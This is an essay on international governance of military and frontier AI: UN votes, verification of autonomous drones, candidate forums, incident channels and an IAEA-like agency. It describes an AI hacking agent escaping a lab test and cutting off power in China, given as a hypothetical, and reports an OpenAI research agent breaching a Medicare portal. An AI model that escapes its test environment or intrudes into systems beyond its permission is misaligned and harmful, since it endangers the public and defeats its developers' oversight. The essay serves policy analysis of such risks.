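The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, states should review new systems for legality, train operators not to trust a computer too readily, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also contained the longer nuclear promise, but the United States removed it before other states signed.

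Neither the REAIM texts nor the declaration is binding, and nobody checks whether signatories follow them. But they show that officials can agree on specific steps more easily than on a definition of control. For example, an army can train its operators to question a computer's output without first defining "meaningful" human control.

The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons each year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on them first. The resolutions differ from year to year, but the votes against them show how the US position changed.

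| | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| **2024** | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| **2025** | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| **2026** | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2026 resolution, adopted on 29 October, called on the CCW's members to begin negotiating "an instrument", as Løvold reported. It didn't say that the instrument should be binding, so the 163 states that voted for it did not necessarily support a treaty. The United States voted for the resolutions under Biden and has voted against them under Trump. A later president could change the vote back, which gives the treaty's supporters some reason to keep the talks going beyond 2028.

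### The same drone with and without an operator

Even if states agree that a person must approve every attack on people, inspectors would struggle to tell whether a weapon complies by examining it. Consider a small drone with a camera, a radio, a computer and an explosive charge. With one version of the software, a soldier steers it all the way to the target. With another, the soldier chooses an area and the computer finds and attacks a target there. The drone looks the same in both cases, and its owner can change the software in minutes.

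Watching a drone fly also doesn't settle whether a human is controlling it. A drone that sends no radio signal might be attacking by itself, or a soldier might be steering it through a fibre-optic cable, as both sides do in Ukraine. Many drones need a person for most of the flight and use software only for the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the link. Most people would say that a human chose the target if the soldier had already picked a tank, but fewer would say so if the software then switched to a different one.

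Investigators have already failed to settle such a case. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had hunted retreating fighters the year before with weapons that included the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. The panel said operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen and attacked a person by itself, and the manufacturer said the drone needed an operator to choose and attack targets.

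Autonomy in a drone is easier to hide than a forbidden training run, because it needs only a software file rather than a building full of chips. To rule it out, inspectors would have to read the weapon's code, which would show an enemy how to jam or deceive it, and then make sure that nobody replaced the code after they left.

### Partial answers

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who work on arms control, proposed a way for a state to prove afterwards that a person had approved an attack. Its army would keep a sealed record of each strike, including the video the operator saw and the command the operator gave, and immediately deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an outside body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the strike. But if somebody later alleged that a drone had acted alone, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint.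 A match would show that the army hadn't invented the record after the complaint.

This would have helped in Libya if the drones' owners had wanted to clear their names. It would also deal with the 36-second problem, because the record would show how long the officer had looked. But a state could run some drones without depositing anything and deny owning them. Armies would also hesitate to open a record that shows an enemy how they find targets. The method is more promising among allies, or for a government that has to answer to its own courts.

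The ICRC has proposed limits that depend less on a definition of control. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Investigators can check some of these limits against what happened on the ground. If a weapon that may attack only radars repeatedly kills cyclists, something is wrong, whether a person or a machine chose the targets. Armies would still dispute individual cases, including whether an attack on a crewed tank targets people. But a ban on targeting people would allow most defences against missiles and drones, so the major powers would give up less than under a general requirement for human approval.

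States can also reduce the danger of accidents between rivals. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 accord that set rules for how American and Soviet naval crews behaved near each other. Governments might promise that an uncrewed boat will keep its distance from a warship, or tell each other how it will react to a warning shot. A rival could see whether the boat kept its distance. The United States and China could agree on this without resolving the talks in Geneva, and they have a practical reason to, since their forces meet regularly in the South China Sea.

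Legal reviews of weapons before an army adopts them are easier still. Many states have a treaty duty to carry them out, but few are known to do so systematically, and almost none publish the results. A government could publish its review method without revealing the weapon. For software that recommends targets, it could say how many suggested targets one officer may handle in an hour and what the officer must check. Other governments couldn't confirm that its army followed the rule in wartime, but its own soldiers could. An officer who received 100 targets an hour when the rule allowed 12 could cite the rule as an order.

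## Which existing forums could host the work?

A country can adopt some measures alone, such as limiting how many targets one army officer handles, but shared rules need a forum where governments can negotiate them, and usually a staff to administer them. No existing forum could do this for AI safety, cyber defence and weapons together. The UN Security Council's formal powers come closest, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

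### Six tests for a host

To handle all three problems, a forum would have to pass six tests:

- The United States and China both take part.
- Members may discuss military uses.
- Members can share secret technical information, such as the details of an unrepaired software flaw.
- The forum can decide when one member objects.
- It can act within days, since an AI agent can do its damage in hours.
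- Its decisions bind members under international law.

The table applies these tests to each forum's written rules or, where it has none, to its usual practice.

| Forum | US and China | Military matters | Secret information | Decides despite one objector | Acts within days | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN General Assembly** | Both | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in emergency session | No, except on UN business such as the budget |
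| **Security Council** | Both | Yes | Closed meetings, but no technical staff for AI | Yes, unless the objector has a veto | Yes | Yes |
| **CCW** | Both | Conventional weapons only | No | No | No | Protocols bind states that join them |
| **Global Dialogue** | Both | No | No | Makes no decisions | No | No |
| **G20** | Both | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | No |
| **G7** | US only | Yes | Informally, among allies | No | Yes | No |
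| **OECD** | US only | No | Some commercial data | No, but a member can abstain | No | Formal decisions do |
| **NATO** | US only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly political promises |
| **Council of Europe** | Neither is a member | No | No | On many matters | No | Treaties bind states that ratify them |
| **Network of AI institutes** | US only | Not so far | Some test results | Makes no rules | Possibly | No |
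| **US–China channel** | Both | Unclear | Whatever each side chooses to send | No | That is its purpose | No |

The Security Council can bind all states if nine of its 15 members vote in favour and no permanent member vetoes. In 2004 all 15 voted for resolution 1540, which obliged states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution could oblige every state to make its developers report escaped AI agents. The permanent members might accept that, since most large powers fear misuse by criminals and terrorists, but they would be very unlikely to vote for a limit on their own laboratories.

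G20 leaders have set up a useful body quickly before. They created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, during the financial crisis. The board is not based on a treaty, and the Bank for International Settlements houses and funds it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). China has been a member from the start.

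The OECD could draft a text for the G20 to endorse. In May 2019 its members adopted principles for AI, and a month later G20 leaders, including Xi Jinping, endorsed principles drawn from them. Britain could try the same route for the Manchester Compact. The 2019 principles were voluntary and general, though, so China's endorsement doesn't mean it would accept a precise testing standard written by an organisation it hasn't joined.

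The G7's best precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which it founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks tend to avoid those countries. The Carnegie Endowment suggests rating countries' AI rules in a similar way, so that companies would hesitate to operate where standards are low. China joined the task force in 2007, so a club of rich democracies can set a standard that outsiders later adopt. But in 2025 the blacklist contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the G7 seems very unlikely to put the United States on a similar list for failing to supervise OpenAI.

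NATO is the best equipped forum for sharing secrets, and it can meet quickly. Its council met within hours of Russian drones entering Poland in September 2025. Allies could use it to compare evidence about an AI-assisted attack. It would be a poor host for global rules, because China would see any NATO standard as directed against it.

### What civilian AI law leaves out

Governments have written most AI rules for civilian use, and an institution built on those rules would inherit their gaps.

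The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the United States but not China. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, which the organisation's 1949 founding statute also excludes from its work. States also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

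The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal research model, so this exclusion could apply. A lawyer could argue that a break-in at a health agency threatens privacy and so brings the test back within the treaty, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agent saw no patient records.

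The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The act covers a system that a company sells to both hospitals and armies, but it exempts a separate version built only for an army until somebody uses that version for another purpose, such as policing. The EU had little choice, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states.

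South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar exemption. The General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, covered only the "non-military domain", as does the Global Dialogue.

These exemptions make it easier for governments to agree on civilian rules, but they would defeat the purpose of a limit on frontier training. If an agreement banned large training runs but exempted those "exclusively" for defence, a laboratory could ask its defence ministry for a contract and carry on, and rivals would fear the exempt runs most.

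States have already covered civilian industry and the military in one treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the United States and China, and lets inspectors into both commercial plants and military sites. By 1997, however, most armies had decided they could manage without chemical weapons, and no large army has decided that about AI.

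### An agent cuts off the power

An imaginary incident shows how the existing forums would work together. An American laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills. Somebody has mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, and the agent gets into the control system of a power company in southern China. It opens circuit breakers, and two million people lose electricity. The Chinese and American navies are both holding exercises near Taiwan that week.

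In the first hour, engineers at the power company call the Chinese authorities. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Nobody abroad knows yet, and the laboratory may not know either, just as OpenAI didn't know in July.

By the sixth hour, Chinese investigators have traced the commands to rented servers in the United States. They still don't know who was in control, since a foreign military would probably rent servers too. China's computer emergency team can ask its American counterpart to block the traffic, and a diplomat can look for a contact in the UN's cyber directory.

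A Chinese official then tries the AI incident channel, where the chain would probably break first. The American who answers has heard nothing from the laboratory. California, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both periods start only when the developer discovers the incident. The American official can honestly say only that he will find out, and he would give the same answer if his government had ordered the attack.

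Even this assumes that the channel is working. Bessent gave no start date for it in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes summarised, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

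Chinese generals may be using a different line, or none. Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Fudan University, citing Reuters, wrote in May that the AI talks had mainly gone through trade negotiators. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported that China had proposed that Bessent and a vice finance minister, Liao Min, lead the talks, although neither man's ministry specialises in AI. So a treasury official who learns in the tenth hour that an agent has escaped from a test would have to tell the Pentagon, which would then have to persuade Chinese officers that this was the cause, after they had spent the night preparing for something worse. Neither government has published a procedure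 for connecting the two lines.

On the second day China asks for a meeting of the Security Council, which can convene within hours. The laboratory has found its logs, and the American ambassador says the blackout was an accident. The Chinese ambassador asks to see the logs. Anyone who read them could also learn how a leading American model breaks into a power grid, so Washington won't hand them over. The Council has no technical staff who could examine them in confidence, and the United States can veto an order to release them. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute should abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but members have largely ignored this rule for decades.

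The General Assembly could hold an emergency session within 24 hours if nine Council members or a majority of all UN members asked for one. It could call for restraint, but it couldn't establish what had happened. The CCW would be of little use because nobody deployed the agent as a weapon. The Global Dialogue doesn't meet again until May 2027. Experts from the network of AI institutes could interpret the logs, but China isn't a member and would have little reason to trust their findings.

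The United States and China at least have a channel they can use. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent had caused a blackout in Warsaw, Poland could have consulted its NATO allies the same day and shown them secret evidence. But none of those allies could have said whether a Chinese test had gone wrong, and Poland has no AI channel to Beijing through which to ask. In the same position, India would have no such channel and no such allies to consult.

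Civil aviation has a rule that would help with the logs. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down leads the investigation, and the country that built it may send a representative to take part. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators went to China and helped recover data from the recorders, although relations between the two countries were poor. Three years later China still hadn't published a final report, so giving foreign experts access doesn't guarantee that the public learns the cause.

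For AI incidents, the access would have to run the other way, because the developer holds most of the evidence. China could name a few engineers in advance, and the United States would admit them to a secure room at the laboratory. There they could read the logs from the hours before the blackout, but not take copies. The engineers would still learn something about how the model attacks, but American officials might accept that if the alternative was a Chinese government that believed it was under attack.

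### One body or several?

A single organisation could put military officers, technical experts and the people who answer the AI channel in one building, and could use one definition of an incident. The United Nations Foundation reported that participants at a meeting of diplomats in February named the lack of shared definitions of harm and of safety thresholds as a major gap.

Governments have drifted into what political scientists call a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one issue, with none in charge of the others. In climate policy, for example, the main UN treaty operates alongside a separate agreement on the ozone layer, a scientific panel, development banks and networks of cities.

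The Carnegie Endowment expects the same for AI and sees advantages in it. Governments can choose the members to suit the task, for instance by including every country in talks on access to AI but only a few in talks on chips. They can also start with voluntary rules where a treaty isn't possible. The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and "forum shopping", in which a state uses whichever body suits it best. For example, a Chinese official who dislikes a British testing standard can propose a different one at the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

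Most researchers who have compared the options prefer to improve the present arrangement. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) called it a weak regime complex and wanted better coordination between existing institutions and more capacity within them. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* described attempts to centralise as premature. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, was more critical of the "complex web of competing initiatives" and called for enforceable commitments. Her criticism still applies two years later, as there are more initiatives but still very few enforceable commitments.

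The best argument for a single body is that it lets countries trade concessions. For example, the United States could share software fixes found by its strongest models, and in return China could promptly report incidents at its laboratories. If each concession sets back the side making it by 1 unit and benefits the other side by 3, both gain from the exchange.

| | Value to the United States | Value to China |
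|---|---|---|
| **The United States shares repairs** | −1 | 3 |
| **China reports incidents** | 3 | −1 |
| **Both** | 2 | 2 |

In separate talks, each government would refuse the concession asked of it. In joint talks, both gain by accepting.

But if talks are joined, one failure can end them all. Suppose that talks on safety, cyber defence and weapons each have a 20% chance of collapsing in a given year, independently of one another. Held separately, each has an 80% chance of surviving the year. If one collapse ends all three, the chance that they survive is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the three talks are equally valuable, joint talks that survive would have to achieve about 56% more than separate talks that survive to make up for that risk.

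Keeping subjects apart doesn't fully protect them either. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended its climate talks with the United States as well as several military ones, though the visit had nothing to do with climate change. It helped that the two countries had a second place to meet. China had cut off only the bilateral talks, so both still attended the UN climate conference that November.

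The 2026 talks separate some subjects and link others. Washington kept chip export controls out of its September proposal for incident alerts, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That made the proposal easier to accept but removed the concession China probably wants most. The AI talks are still tied to the trade talks, and Trump and Xi will also have to deal with tariff cuts when they meet in Miami, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Neither government has announced an exchange of concessions between AI and trade, so they are taking the risk of linking the two while gaining little from it.

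Several bodies with a few firm links between them would suit the three problems better than a single body. The CCW's experts can keep working on weapons until 2028, while engineers compare tests and cyber agencies exchange warnings. The links should be routine and specific, such as one definition of an incident for every channel and an officer on the military line who can reach the AI line at any hour. Governments can still trade concessions in pairs, as in the table. If one trade failed, the others could continue.

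### An atomic agency for AI

The best-known proposal for a single body came from three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In spring 2023 they called for a superintelligence agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect projects above a certain capability level and could restrict dangerous ones. Guterres soon supported the idea. The 20 countries that called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 also wanted UN members to explore a new institution, but they didn't name the IAEA as a model.

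The original took a long time to build:

- In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed it in a speech to the UN.
- In July 1957 its statute took effect.
- In 1971, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had taken effect, its board approved the model agreement under which inspectors check all of a country's declared nuclear material.
- In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the board approved a protocol that gives them more power to look for undeclared work.

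It took three and a half years to found the agency, about 17 to give it comprehensive inspections, and more than 43 to give it those wider powers. The Soviet government resisted strong inspections until the early 1960s. If leaders proposed an AI agency in Miami and it followed the same schedule, it would open in 2030, and AI could change radically before its inspectors had useful powers.

Some of the IAEA's work would suit AI much better than the rest.

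| What the IAEA does | Would it work for AI? |
|---|---|
| **Accounts for uranium and plutonium** | Partly. Inspectors could count advanced chips, but anyone can copy software |
| **Writes safety standards and sends experts to states that ask** | Yes, for example on how to isolate a hacking test |
| **Passes on warnings of accidents** | Yes, if the developer notices the accident |
| **Helps poorer states use the technology safely** | Yes, but it can't withdraw a published model from a state that breaks the conditions |
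| **Reports violations to the Security Council** | Poorly, because the likeliest violators have vetoes |

The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the nuclear model transfers well to AI. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large programmes that even governments struggle to hide, whereas most parts of AI other than the best chips spread easily. Private companies lead AI development and have little commercial reason to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union had also frightened each other into restraint before they supported strict controls on other countries, and as of 2024 nothing comparable had happened with AI.

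The comparison with the IAEA is also difficult because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors. An AI agency would have to spend most of its time in those two countries, which the IAEA inspects least.

The IAEA's voting rules are still worth copying. Its 35-member board can decide most matters by majority, and in February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because if one member requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In an AI treaty, the same rule would prevent a suspected state from vetoing its own inspection, which the United States or China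 could do under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Nobody knows how well the rule would work against a great power, since no state has requested such an inspection.

States could agree to warn each other of accidents much sooner than they could agree to inspections. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Experts met at the IAEA that summer and drafted a convention in about four weeks. It took effect six months after the explosion. A state must now immediately warn any country that a serious civilian nuclear accident may affect. Governments can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers said they would.

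An AI convention could copy that division. States would have to pass on reports of agents that escaped from company tests, but could choose whether to report escapes from military tests. Under such a rule, Australia could have expected the US government to notify it in August, when OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach, if American law had required the company to report the breach to the government.
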